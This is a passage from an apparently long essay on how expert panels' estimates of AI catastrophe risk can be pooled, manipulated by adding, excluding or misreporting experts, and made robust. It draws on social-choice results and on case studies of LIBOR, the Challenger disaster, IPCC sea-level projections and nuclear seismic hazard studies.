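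A company that wants acceptance can also add estimates, and the logarithmic pool is especially easy to lower. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so if any expert with positive weight reports exactly zero, the pooled estimate is zero, unless another expert reports exactly 1, which makes the pool undefined. Banning reports of exactly zero wouldn't solve the problem. Once the competitor has added three experts at 0.05, the company can restore acceptance by adding one at 0.00008, an estimate that would look unremarkable on this panel.

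The linear pool has the opposite weakness. Once a single 0.05 is on the panel, the company needs 46 new experts who all report zero to bring the average back within the limit. If they reported a more plausible 0.0002, it would need 58. Raising the average above the limit is easier than lowering it because the limit is close to the bottom of the probability scale. An estimate can be at most 0.001 below the limit, but it can be up to 0.999 above it. One high estimate can therefore outweigh dozens of low ones, as one expert's figures did in an earthquake study for American nuclear plants.

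Under the maximum, as the first section explained, adding low estimates can't help the company at all.

### Outliers and informed dissenters

In robust statistics, the breakdown point measures this kind of weakness. It is the smallest share of bad data that can move a method's result arbitrarily far. One bad number can move an average that far, however large the sample. For the median, at least half the data must be bad.

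Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with a 1907 study by the statistician Francis Galton, who collected about 800 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few absurd guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median, but a single guess of a million would have raised the average by about 1,250 pounds, roughly doubling it.

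The breakdown point doesn't translate exactly into the counts for a risk panel, because probabilities can't go beyond 0 and 1. A regulator cares about whether the result crosses her limit, and a small movement can be enough. A single 0.05 moves the linear pool by less than 0.01, but that still causes a rejection. The logarithmic pool is an average on a scale with no ends, so by the statistical measure one bad number can break it down. Forcing a rejection there takes three entries at 0.05 only because 0.05 isn't very extreme on that scale.

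A high breakdown point also has a drawback for a regulator, because an extreme estimate may be well founded. Using the median would protect the worked panel from four planted experts who estimate 0.05, but it would give no more weight to four experts who had independently discovered that the model could help design a pathogen.

Social choice theorists use the term "control by adding voters" for influencing an election by admitting new participants. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick analysed elections in which the person in charge knows how a group of unregistered people would vote and can register a limited number of them. They asked how hard it is to compute whether she can make her candidate win. This is easy under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins. It can be hard under Condorcet voting, where the winner must beat every rival in a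 head-to-head contest, and that difficulty might give a large election some protection against this kind of control.

A risk panel has no such protection. Each candidate has one relevant number, their estimate, and under all four rules in the table a higher estimate never makes rejection less likely. An official who wants a rejection can rank the available experts by estimate and add them to the panel, highest first, until the verdict changes. She may not need to ask for their estimates, since many AI researchers have published theirs.

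### When the other experts respond

The counts assume that the original panel members keep reporting honestly after the new expert arrives. A linear pool gives them a reason not to, since each can lower the average by reporting a lower estimate than she believes. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, work out what happens when everyone does this.

In the model, a society has to divide its wealth between possible outcomes, like someone buying insurance against some events and not others. It bases the division on the average of the probabilities its members report. The members all want the society to be wealthy and have the same attitude to risk, so they disagree only about probabilities. They know one another's beliefs, but the planner who calculates the average doesn't.

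If their utility is the logarithm of wealth and there are two equally priced outcomes, the best division gives each outcome a share of the wealth equal to its probability. A member with belief pᵢ therefore values an average of q at

pᵢ log q + (1 − pᵢ) log (1 − q),

which is highest when q equals pᵢ. She wants the average to match her own belief. The result to look for is a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can do better by changing only her own.

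Suppose two members hold beliefs of 0.2 and 0.4. The first tries to pull the average down and the second tries to pull it up. The first reports 0, the lowest possible value, and the second reports 0.8, which makes the average 0.4, exactly what the second believes. If one belief had been below 0.5 and the other above it, the members would have reported 0 and 1, and the average would have been 0.5 whatever their exact beliefs.

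For n members and two outcomes, Chambers and colleagues prove that the equilibrium average is

median (p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n).

On the panel of six, this means taking the median of eleven numbers, the six beliefs and the five fractions from 1/6 to 5/6. That median is 0.05. In equilibrium, the first five experts report zero and the sixth reports 0.3, so the average is also 0.05.

So when everyone is strategic, the linear pool gives the same number as the worst-case rule. A regulator might have chosen averaging to limit the sixth expert to a sixth of the influence, but that expert ends up with all of it. The written record would also be misleading, because it would show five experts putting the probability of catastrophe at zero and one putting it at 30%, when nobody on the panel believes either figure.

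On a panel of n members, the average equals the highest belief if no belief is above 1/n. A single dissenter has less power on a larger panel, because if everyone else reports zero, even a report of 1 raises the average to only 1/n. But with a limit of 0.001, she could still force a rejection on any panel with fewer than 1,000 members.

A release decision differs from this model because the regulator can only accept or reject, and experts may not know one another's beliefs. Having only two outcomes makes the dissenter's choice simpler. If she only wants a rejection, she can report 1, and the average of six reports will be at least 0.167 whatever the others report.

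With three outcomes, strategic reporting can also distort an estimate on which everyone agrees. Chambers and colleagues give an example, adapted here to AI. One expert divides her probability equally between misuse and no catastrophe, and another divides his equally between loss of control and no catastrophe, so both put the chance of no catastrophe at one half. In equilibrium, each reports only one third for no catastrophe, to leave more probability for the type of catastrophe the other rules out. The panel's average is then one third for each outcome, which puts the total risk of catastrophe at two thirds, although both experts believe it is one half. Both would prefer an average of one half for no catastrophe and one quarter for each type of catastrophe, but neither can produce that average by changing only their own report.

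### Honest reports of whole distributions

Paying experts for accuracy can discourage misreporting, but that won't work for an event that may be decades away or may leave nobody to collect the payment. In *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, Laraki and Varloot (2021) look for rules under which experts do best by reporting honestly, even without payments. They are concerned with real committees, and mention controversies over conflicts of interest on the panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows the panels' recommendations about 70% of the time.

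Laraki and Varloot's rules apply to outcomes on an ordered scale, such as the severity of an earthquake or the number of deaths in a catastrophe. Each expert submits a probability distribution over the scale. For each threshold on the scale, the regulator works out from each distribution the probability that the outcome will not exceed it, then combines these probabilities with a rule that can't be manipulated, such as the median or the minimum. The combined probabilities form a new distribution. Laraki and Varloot call such a rule level-strategyproof because no expert can move the panel's probability for any threshold closer to her own by misreporting.

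Suppose the scale has three levels: no catastrophe, a catastrophe with up to 100 million deaths, and a worse one. The first expert gives the middle level a probability of 0.0009 and the worst level 0.0001. The second gives them 0.0001 and 0.0004. The first expert's probability for any catastrophe is therefore higher, at 0.001 compared with 0.0005, but the second's is higher for the worst level. If the regulator takes the higher probability at each threshold, she gets 0.001 for any catastrophe and 0.0004 for the worst level, which leaves 0.0006 for the middle.

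These numbers form a coherent distribution, although neither expert holds it. The worst-case rule can therefore be extended to a severity scale, with a stricter limit for worse catastrophes, and experts who want the result near their own beliefs still have no reason to exaggerate. The rule belongs to a small family in which the regulator ranks the experts' numbers at each threshold and always takes the same position, such as the lowest or second-lowest. Laraki and Varloot prove that no other level-strategyproof rules treat all experts equally while preserving both certainty and plausibility. A rule preserves certainty if the result gives probability 1 to anything every expert is sure of. It preserves plausibility if the result gives a positive probability to any range of the scale that every expert considers possible with positive probability.

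If the regulator gives up the second of these requirements, she can use a rule that reflects more than one expert's view. At every threshold, the proportional-cumulative rule takes the median of the experts' numbers together with the fractions 1/n, 2/n and so on. Chambers and colleagues found the same formula for strategic averaging. On the panel of six it gives 0.05 for catastrophe, but this time the experts have reported what they believe. A regulator who expects her experts to exaggerate under an average could use this rule instead and get the same result for the total risk, along with honest reports.

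The guarantee still depends on the experts judging the result by how close it is to their own probabilities at the thresholds. Other researchers have designed rules for experts who compare the probabilities outcome by outcome. Laraki and Varloot show that when there are at least four outcomes, no rule that preserves certainty works for both kinds of experts unless one expert decides everything. The method also requires outcomes with a natural order, which misuse and loss of control don't have.

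### When the estimates are linked

A panel usually has to estimate several connected probabilities, which brings back the opportunity to manipulate. Dietrich and List (2023) prove in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* that a panel that gives a probability only to catastrophe and to its opposite can use the median without giving anyone an opportunity to manipulate. If the panel has to give coherent probabilities to more than one such pair, any rule must have at least one of three faults: some expert can sometimes manipulate it, it sometimes overrides a distribution that everyone shares, or one expert always decides the result.

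If nobody can manipulate a rule, the panel's probability for an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Otherwise, an expert could change the panel's probability for one event by misreporting on another. This condition is the eventwise independence from the comparison of pooling formulas, and only linear pools satisfy it while also respecting a consensus. But every linear pool violates reinforcement monotonicity, as the example with 10 and 20 showed, unless it gives one expert all the weight.

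This theorem doesn't apply to the worst-case rule because the rule doesn't produce a single coherent distribution. On the panel of six, the highest probability for catastrophe is 0.05 and the highest for no catastrophe is 0.99999, which add up to more than 1. This causes little trouble for a regulator who only needs to compare one total with one limit, but more when she combines several estimates in a calculation.

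In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the result from probabilities to any quantities that are linked in groups of three or more, such as two factors and their product. They prove that any rule can be manipulated if it accepts every consistent set of estimates from each expert, always returns a consistent result, treats the experts equally, and doesn't favour one of two opposing views in advance.

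In the two-factor example from the previous section, one expert puts the chance of a dangerously capable model at 0.1 and the chance that its safeguards fail at 0.005. A second expert reverses those numbers. Suppose a third expert puts both at 0.05. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.0005 for each of the first two experts and 0.0025 for the third. The median of these products is 0.0005, below the limit. But the median of each factor is 0.05, and multiplying those medians gives 0.0025, above the limit.

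The regulator could settle the inconsistency with the premise-based approach, always calculating the total from the median of each factor. No expert could then pull a factor's median towards her own view by misreporting that view. But the first expert, who thinks the total of 0.0025 is five times too high, can still manipulate it. If she reports 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the chance of a capable model, the median for that factor falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the total becomes 0.0005, exactly what she believes. She has understated the chance of a capable model by a factor of ten and moved the panel's estimate of it further from her real view. Anyone who later used that estimate for another purpose would be relying on a false number.

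Dietrich and List identify one case in which the problem disappears. If the experts can be ranked so that a more worried expert gives at least as high an estimate for every quantity, the same person is in the middle each time, so the medians are all her estimates and are as consistent as she is. That might be roughly true of a panel divided between people who worry about everything and people who worry about nothing. No such ranking exists if one expert is more worried about powerful models and another is more worried about weak safeguards.

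An expert who has an opportunity to manipulate the result will take it only if she knows roughly what the others will report, can work out which false report would help her, and is willing to submit it. Dietrich and List hope that these conditions often fail in practice, especially when a panel discusses its views before reporting them and a member would lose face by suddenly changing hers. That hope is reasonable for academics with no stake in the result, but much less so for panel members whose employers gain or lose money with every small change in the panel's estimate.

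### A panel of banks

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark interest rate used to price loans and other financial contracts around the world. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. To limit the effect of extreme estimates, the administrators discarded the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. But the banks held contracts whose value depended on the result, so they had a financial stake in the estimates they submitted.

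On 27 June 2012, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million for misconduct over LIBOR and its euro equivalent, EURIBOR. Barclays had taken requests from its own derivatives traders into account when it made its submissions. The fine was the largest the FSA had ever imposed (*Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR*), and it would have been £85 million if the bank hadn't settled early (*Final Notice*, 2012).

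The regulator counted at least 173 requests to Barclays' submitters about US dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009, including 11 that originated with traders outside the bank (Mortgage Solutions, 2012). It also counted at least 58 requests for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR over similar periods.

A bank could still move the average by submitting an extreme rate, even though the administrators discarded the highest and lowest submissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sixteen banks submit rates of 5.00%, 5.01% and so on up to 5.15%. After the administrators discard the four highest and four lowest, the remaining eight run from 5.04% to 5.11% and average 5.075%. Now suppose the bank at 5.04% submits 5.20% instead. The administrators discard the 5.20%, but the eight they keep now include 5.12%, which they would otherwise have discarded, in place of 5.04%. The average rises to 5.085%.

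The false submission moved the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point even though it was excluded from the average. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, that change is worth about $250,000. If a second bank joins in by raising its submission from 5.05% to 5.20%, the rate rises by another hundredth of a point. Barclays had a reason to seek such help, and Family Wealth Report quotes the FSA's finding that Barclays also tried to influence other banks' EURIBOR submissions.

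The traders wanted whatever rate would benefit their positions, not one closer to an honest estimate, so the theorems about medians and quantiles don't apply to them. A median would have limited how far one bank could move the rate, but a bank near the middle could still have moved it a little.

Barclays also had a motive unrelated to its contracts. During the financial crisis, a high LIBOR submission suggested that other banks didn't trust Barclays enough to lend to it cheaply. According to Family Wealth Report, the bank lowered its submissions because senior managers worried about negative media coverage. An AI company that supplies a public estimate of its own model's risk has a similar reason to keep the number low, even if nobody there would profit from a particular contract.

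The regulator, the FSA, was slow to notice. Barclays telephoned it in March and April 2008, and an internal review later described those calls as among the clearest signs the FSA had received about a specific firm. The review concluded that the FSA should have considered it likely, from all the information it had, that banks were submitting artificially low rates. The FSA had been preoccupied with the financial crisis, and neither submitting to LIBOR nor administering it was a regulated activity.

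The traders had to ask someone else to change a bank's submission, so investigators could at least count the requests. They could also compare the submissions with what the bank was paying to borrow. An expert who shades her own estimate of AI catastrophe doesn't need to ask anyone, and there is no market rate to compare her estimate with.

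## How can excluding dissenters force acceptance?

Under the worst-case rule, a competitor who wants to block a release needs only one estimate above the limit, while a company that wants the release has to get every such estimate excluded. Objecting to experts one by one would be slow and easy to notice. Writing a general rule about whom to invite, what to ask them or which evidence counts is simpler, because it can remove a whole group of high estimates before the panel meets. Some panels can also expel a sitting member under formal rules, as in earthquake studies for nuclear plants, but high estimates can be excluded without expelling anyone or altering a number.

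### How high estimates drop out

Suppose the sixth expert in the example panel works for a small non-profit and has never published at a leading AI conference. An official who admits only authors from those conferences would exclude her without looking at her estimate. He would also miss many researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less there, as AI Impacts noted about its own survey. Barring everyone with a financial interest in the company would prevent some bias, but it would also exclude the employees who have seen its unpublished test results. Both rules have a respectable purpose, so an outsider can't tell from the rule alone whether the official chose it for its effect on the range of estimates.

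The wording of the question can exclude an expert's estimate even if she stays on the panel. Suppose the sixth expert thinks most of the danger will come late in the ten-year period, and attributes only 0.0006 of her 0.05 to the first two years. If the regulator asks only about those two years but keeps the limit at 0.001, her answer supports release. A consistent regulator would reduce the limit in proportion to the period, to 0.0002, and still reject. Narrowing the question to one kind of harm has a similar effect. If most of her 0.05 comes from loss of control and the regulator asks only about engineered pathogens, her answer could fall below the limit although she is as worried as before.

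The body that decides which estimates count may also require published evidence or a calculation behind each estimate. Either requirement filters out careless guesses. But publication takes time (AI Impacts took about 21 months to publish its latest survey), and AI companies keep much of the evidence about their models private. METR's reviewers saw some of Anthropic's internal data but couldn't publish everything behind their conclusions. Calculations are hardest to produce for new kinds of failure, because the best data are about harms that have already happened.

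If analysts can't calculate the risk of a scenario, they may leave it out. Suppose a risk model gives 0.0003 for pathogens and 0.0002 for cyberattacks, and omits loss of control because nobody knows how to model it. The total is 0.0005, so the regulator accepts the risk. In effect, she has counted the missing risk as zero, which may be lower than any expert's estimate.

Pressure for consensus affects the experts themselves. If the six have to sign a joint statement, five will willingly sign that the risk is below one in a thousand, and the sixth must sign too, refuse or ask for a footnote. Discussion alone need not create this pressure. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics and concerned forecasters never had to agree, and their medians stayed far apart.

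Even if all six experts report in full, the regulator's summary can omit the highest estimate. The middle half of the estimates runs from 0.0001 to 0.0008, and a reader who saw only that range and the median would not know that one expert put the risk at fifty times the limit.

### What exclusion assumes

An official who leaves out the sixth expert might say that he is taking no position on whether she is right. But if he then accepts the release, he has taken one. Let q be the chance that her figure, 0.05, is the right one, and suppose that otherwise the right figure is the average of the other five, 0.00032. The expected risk is then

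0.05q + 0.00032(1 − q).

It exceeds the limit of 0.001 when q is greater than

(0.001 − 0.00032) / (0.05 − 0.00032) ≈ 0.014.

Accepting the release therefore makes sense only if the official is at least 98.6% sure that the expert is wrong. The linear pool has the same threshold, so the argument also applies to a regulator who uses expected risk instead of the worst-case rule.

Being 98.6% confident that the expert is wrong is sometimes justified, for example if she misplaced a decimal point or relied on a test that its designers have withdrawn. That confidence is much harder to justify when the only argument against her is that five colleagues disagree, especially if all five have read the same papers. If dissenters like her were right one time in twenty, the expected risk would be 0.0028, nearly three times the limit.

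The obvious objection is that this reasoning gives extreme claims too much power. The higher the dissenter's estimate, the less credible she has to be:

| Dissenter's estimate | Chance of being right above which expected risk exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.07% |

Someone who announces that catastrophe is certain needs only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being right. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging: a stranger makes a threat so enormous that even a tiny chance that it's true seems to justify paying him.

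One reply is that probabilities can't exceed 1, so the required chance can't fall below 0.07%. A regulator can reasonably be more than 99.93% sure that a stranger with no evidence is wrong. She can also lower her confidence in a claim as it becomes more extreme. A claimant can make up 0.5 as easily as 0.05, but gains almost nothing by exaggerating if the regulator thinks the higher figure is a tenth as likely to be right.

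These replies are weaker if the claimant can also exaggerate the harm, because the tolerance limit falls as the loss grows. The regulator should therefore define the catastrophe and set its tolerance limit before she hears any estimates. She should also apply the same arithmetic to refusing the release. If an equally credible expert estimates a 0.05 chance that refusal will lead to an equally bad catastrophe, the two claims largely cancel out.

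I think the objection rules out admitting everyone, but it doesn't rule out requiring an official who excludes a qualified expert to say how likely he thinks she is to be right, and to give a reason that concerns her evidence.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

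The managers had not shown that the engineers were wrong. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed. Feynman thought a fairer figure for mature rockets might be 1 in 50, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. They put the Shuttle in a different category and so excluded the most relevant record. Feynman noted that the same officials cited their own past successes when it suited them, and asked why their figure was so far from the engineers' if they relied on engineering judgment.

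NASA also narrowed what it counted as a failure. Under the aviation regulator's rules, a cracked turbine blade is a failure. After inspectors found cracks in many blades in the Shuttle's main engines, NASA came to count only complete fractures, so by its definition no engine had failed. Officials reasoned similarly about the rubber seals in the booster rockets, one of which later failed on Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so Feynman took the erosion as a warning.

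The engineers disagreed. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, and those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's managers 1 in 100,000. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a panel of the managers and the manufacturer would have accepted the engines, but adding either the Marshall engineers or the consultant would have reversed the decision. An official could have secured acceptance with a rule that sounds sensible, such as admitting only the people who built the engines and those who run the programme.

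Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. If the second explanation is right, the engineers' estimates went unused even though nobody decided to exclude them.

Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, but only 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure and 1% sure of the engineers' should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' after the accident. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. A regulator weighing the risk of AI catastrophe can't expect evidence like this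 to settle her experts' disagreement, at least not while the decision can still be changed.

Feynman was a dissenter on the commission. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that the chairman, William Rogers, tried to persuade him to tone down his criticism, and that Feynman threatened to resign if the commission left it out. The criticism appeared as Appendix F. Few dissenters have as much leverage as Feynman, a Nobel laureate whose resignation would have made news.

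### Sea-level rise without faster ice loss

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. In its Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. The IPCC labelled this range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". For this range, the IPCC assumed that the extra flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea would continue at its 1993–2003 rate. If the flow increased with warming, the upper end would rise by a further 0.1 to 0.2 metres, and the IPCC could not rule out a larger increase.

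The IPCC had serious reasons for leaving out the full effects of faster ice flow. Scientists had recently seen glaciers speed up, which undermined the IPCC's earlier conclusion that rapid ice loss was very unlikely this century. But the IPCC said that models of the key processes did not yet exist, and that it had omitted the full effects "because a basis in published literature is lacking". Its authors did not think they could assign a likelihood to faster flow.

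The result was a narrower headline range at a time when scientists had become less certain about the ice. The previous report, from 2001, had an upper limit of 0.88 metres, so some journalists wrote that the IPCC had reduced its projection. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist who had been in the German delegation, explained in RealClimate (2007) that the comparison was wrong because the 2001 figure included some uncertainty about ice flow in Greenland, was for a slightly later date and came from a wider confidence interval.

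A coastal planner might accept a building site only if the highest projected sea-level rise is at most 0.6 metres. She would accept the site based on the IPCC's headline range, but she would reject it if she added the IPCC's own illustration of faster ice flow under the highest emissions, which raises the top of the range to about 0.76 metres. The illustration is a pivotal estimate that the IPCC published but left out of the range most readers would use.

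Rahmstorf's delegation had proposed removing ice flow from the table and discussing it separately. The numbers would have been slightly lower, but readers would have known what they covered. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors said they couldn't recalculate the range quickly. Rahmstorf also noted that sea level had risen about 50% faster since 1961 than the models implied, and thought a rise of more than a metre could not be ruled out. Three years later, RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments that had all concluded the rise could exceed a metre by 2100.

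Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's search for agreement had focused policymakers' attention on expected outcomes, when they also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. Other methods were available, such as asking experts directly for their probabilities, according to an extract in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*.

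*A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon and colleagues, 2008) replied for the IPCC's authors that these criticisms were misleading, and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. *Response* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) answered that readers notice the numbers in a table and often ignore the qualifications around them. The summary did contain the warnings, but a planner who follows a worst-case rule compares numbers with a limit, so a warning without a number can't change her decision.

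The evidence for pressure to agree is weaker than the critics suggested. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed participants about why the IPCC gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, quotes their finding that the interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. New observations were the main reason the projection was missing, although the way the IPCC selected authors and divided up the chapters also made it harder to produce one. Another IPCC working group published a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level rise and stated its confidence in that range, so the first group could have done something similar.

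In this case, a high estimate could be left out because careful people declined to publish numbers they couldn't defend. The same could easily happen with AI. If a safety institute published a table of risks from pathogens and cyberattacks, which it could model, but discussed loss of control only in a footnote, a regulator could approve a release based on the table alone.

### Bias without false results

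In 1978, John Mercer warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. His colleague, the climate scientist James Hansen (2007), recalled that other scientists gained authority by calling the warning alarmist. It seemed to him that researchers who played down the dangers also did better at getting funding. This is one person's impression, but two theoretical models show how selective support could bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest.

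Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model a tactic of the American tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted genuine research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Each scientist tests whichever treatment she currently thinks is better and shares her results with colleagues. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and run no tests themselves. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that make the new treatment look worse.

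In many of the simulations, the scientists all came to believe the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist depends on small studies, which often give the wrong result by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, it will work for fewer than half the patients in about 26% of ten-patient studies, but in fewer than 0.1% of thousand-patient studies. A propagandist with money can also run studies himself and publish only the favourable ones. He does best by dividing his budget among the smallest studies that people will still accept.

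Suppose an AI model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 trials. A ten-trial test will show no failures 99% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When failures are this rare, a company could publish nearly all its small tests, and almost all of them would be reassuring.

Policymakers in the model resist the propagandist better when they consult more scientists directly. If they consult the same number while the field grows, their beliefs often become less accurate, since the propagandist has more stray results to choose from. The model probably exaggerates his power, because the policymakers never ask how he chose the studies. They can also count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, his influence weakened but the pattern remained.

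The scientists the tobacco industry favoured dissented from a growing consensus. Under the lowest-estimate rule, a government that kept them on its panel would have helped the industry.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how industry selects researchers instead of results. Its first example is drugs that doctors prescribed to suppress irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. A cautious group around Harvard tested whether patients taking such drugs survived. Other researchers measured only whether the heartbeat became more regular, which was faster, cheaper and more favourable to the drugs. Pharmaceutical companies funded the second group. When one of its members, Robert Winkle, found potentially deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

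The funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Researchers such as Joel Morganroth could truthfully say that industry money hadn't changed their views, because the companies had chosen them for views they already held.

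In the accompanying model, researchers use methods that make a harmful drug look better or worse, and industry pays for extra trials by those whose methods favour the drug. Newcomers learn their methods from existing researchers, and their chance of learning from each one is proportional to the number of trials that researcher runs. If 20 researchers each run 75 trials per round and five use a favourable method, a newcomer has a 25% chance of learning that method. If industry pays for another 100 trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 44%. In the simulations, even small amounts of funding made the field significantly less likely to reach the right conclusion. Industry had no such influence when all researchers used equally unbiased methods, because it had nobody to favour.

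Independent funding made the bias worse when the public agency supported the most productive researchers, because industry had already helped its favourites become productive. It reduced the bias only when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity. An admitting body that chose experts by publication record would make the same mistake. If it took the five most productive of the 20 researchers in the example, it would admit only the industry's five favourites, even though it had excluded no dissenter by name. It could disregard work done with AI companies' money, computing credits or privileged access, but it would then lose much of the research by people who have examined the newest models closely.

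## How did nuclear regulators decide whose earthquake estimates count?

Engineers who design a nuclear power plant need to know how much shaking it must survive. In the eastern United States, strong earthquakes are so rare that engineers can't work this out from the historical record, and qualified specialists interpret the limited evidence differently. In the 1980s, two research teams asked specialists to estimate the hazard at largely the same plants, and the two teams' average estimates were very different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants, then helped pay for a procedure for deciding how much each specialist's view should count.

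### Two studies of the same plants

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one study for the commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which represents nuclear utilities, sponsored the other. Both teams published their results in 1989. They used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the method. In simplified form, the analyst adds up the contributions of all the earthquake sources near the plant:

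yearly rate of shaking above level a = ν₁P₁(a) + … + νₛPₛ(a).

Here νᵢ is the number of significant earthquakes per year from source i, such as a fault. Pᵢ(a) is the chance that one of them shakes the site harder than level a, averaged over its possible magnitudes and distances. Specialists in earthquake sources supply the rates and magnitudes, and specialists in ground motion predict the shaking.

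A modest disagreement about ground motion can become a large one about hazard. Analysts usually assume that the natural logarithm of the shaking follows a normal distribution. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.6. An expert who expects typical shaking to be a quarter of the level that would damage the plant would then estimate about a 1% chance of exceeding that level. A colleague who expects twice as much shaking, or half the damaging level, would estimate about a 12% chance.

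Livermore and EPRI also consulted their experts differently, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). Livermore had one panel for earthquake sources and another for ground motion. It sent the experts written questionnaires and gave each whatever data they asked for. It held no workshops, didn't encourage the experts to discuss their answers, and didn't publish who had given which answer. EPRI gave everyone the same database and formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. The teams met in workshops. EPRI's project staff handled ground motion by weighting several models, so there was no ground-motion panel on which a dissenter could sit.

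At most eastern sites, the two studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly, while the medians differed much less. One reason was that one member of Livermore's five-person ground-motion panel gave assessments well outside the range of the other four, which strongly affected the mean. In an invented example, four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 0.00001 and the fifth puts it at 0.001. The median is 0.00001, but the mean is 0.00021, about 21 times as high. The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean.

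Another reason was how Livermore's analysts handled the experts' uncertainty about earthquake rates. Seismologists often write

log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. In this formula, a reflects how active the area is, and b how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. The commission and the Department of Energy found that the inputs from Livermore's experts lacked the proper correlation between a and b.

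Suppose an expert thinks the right pair is either a = 2 with b = 0.8, or a = 3 with b = 1. Both pairs imply one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every hundred years. On average, they imply 0.00018 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more. If a computer draws a and b independently, it will also combine a = 3 with b = 0.8, which implies an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years. The average for magnitude 7 or more then rises to 0.00072 a year, four times the expert's estimate. A regulator who combines experts' factors separately can make the same kind of error.

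In 1993, Livermore's team published a follow-up with a composite ground-motion model, which largely dealt with the concern about outliers. But its mean estimates were still systematically higher than EPRI's for shaking with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a plant's earthquake risk. So the outlying expert can't explain the whole gap. Meanwhile, the commission had studies done to check that existing plants had enough safety margin against the revised estimates, which it could do without deciding which study was right.

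### What the committee concluded

The commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI also sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members worked from 1993 to 1997. Some sponsors and participants wanted the committee to resolve the difference between the two studies, but it chose instead to recommend a better procedure for future studies.

Budnitz and colleagues, the committee's members, concluded that such studies usually differ more because of how analysts gather and combine expert views than because of the underlying science. They relied on their judgment as experienced practitioners, since the committee deliberately didn't search the old studies for errors and acknowledged that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. But the problem with a and b supports their view, because Livermore's analysts could have avoided it by asking which values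 belonged together, without settling any dispute in geology.

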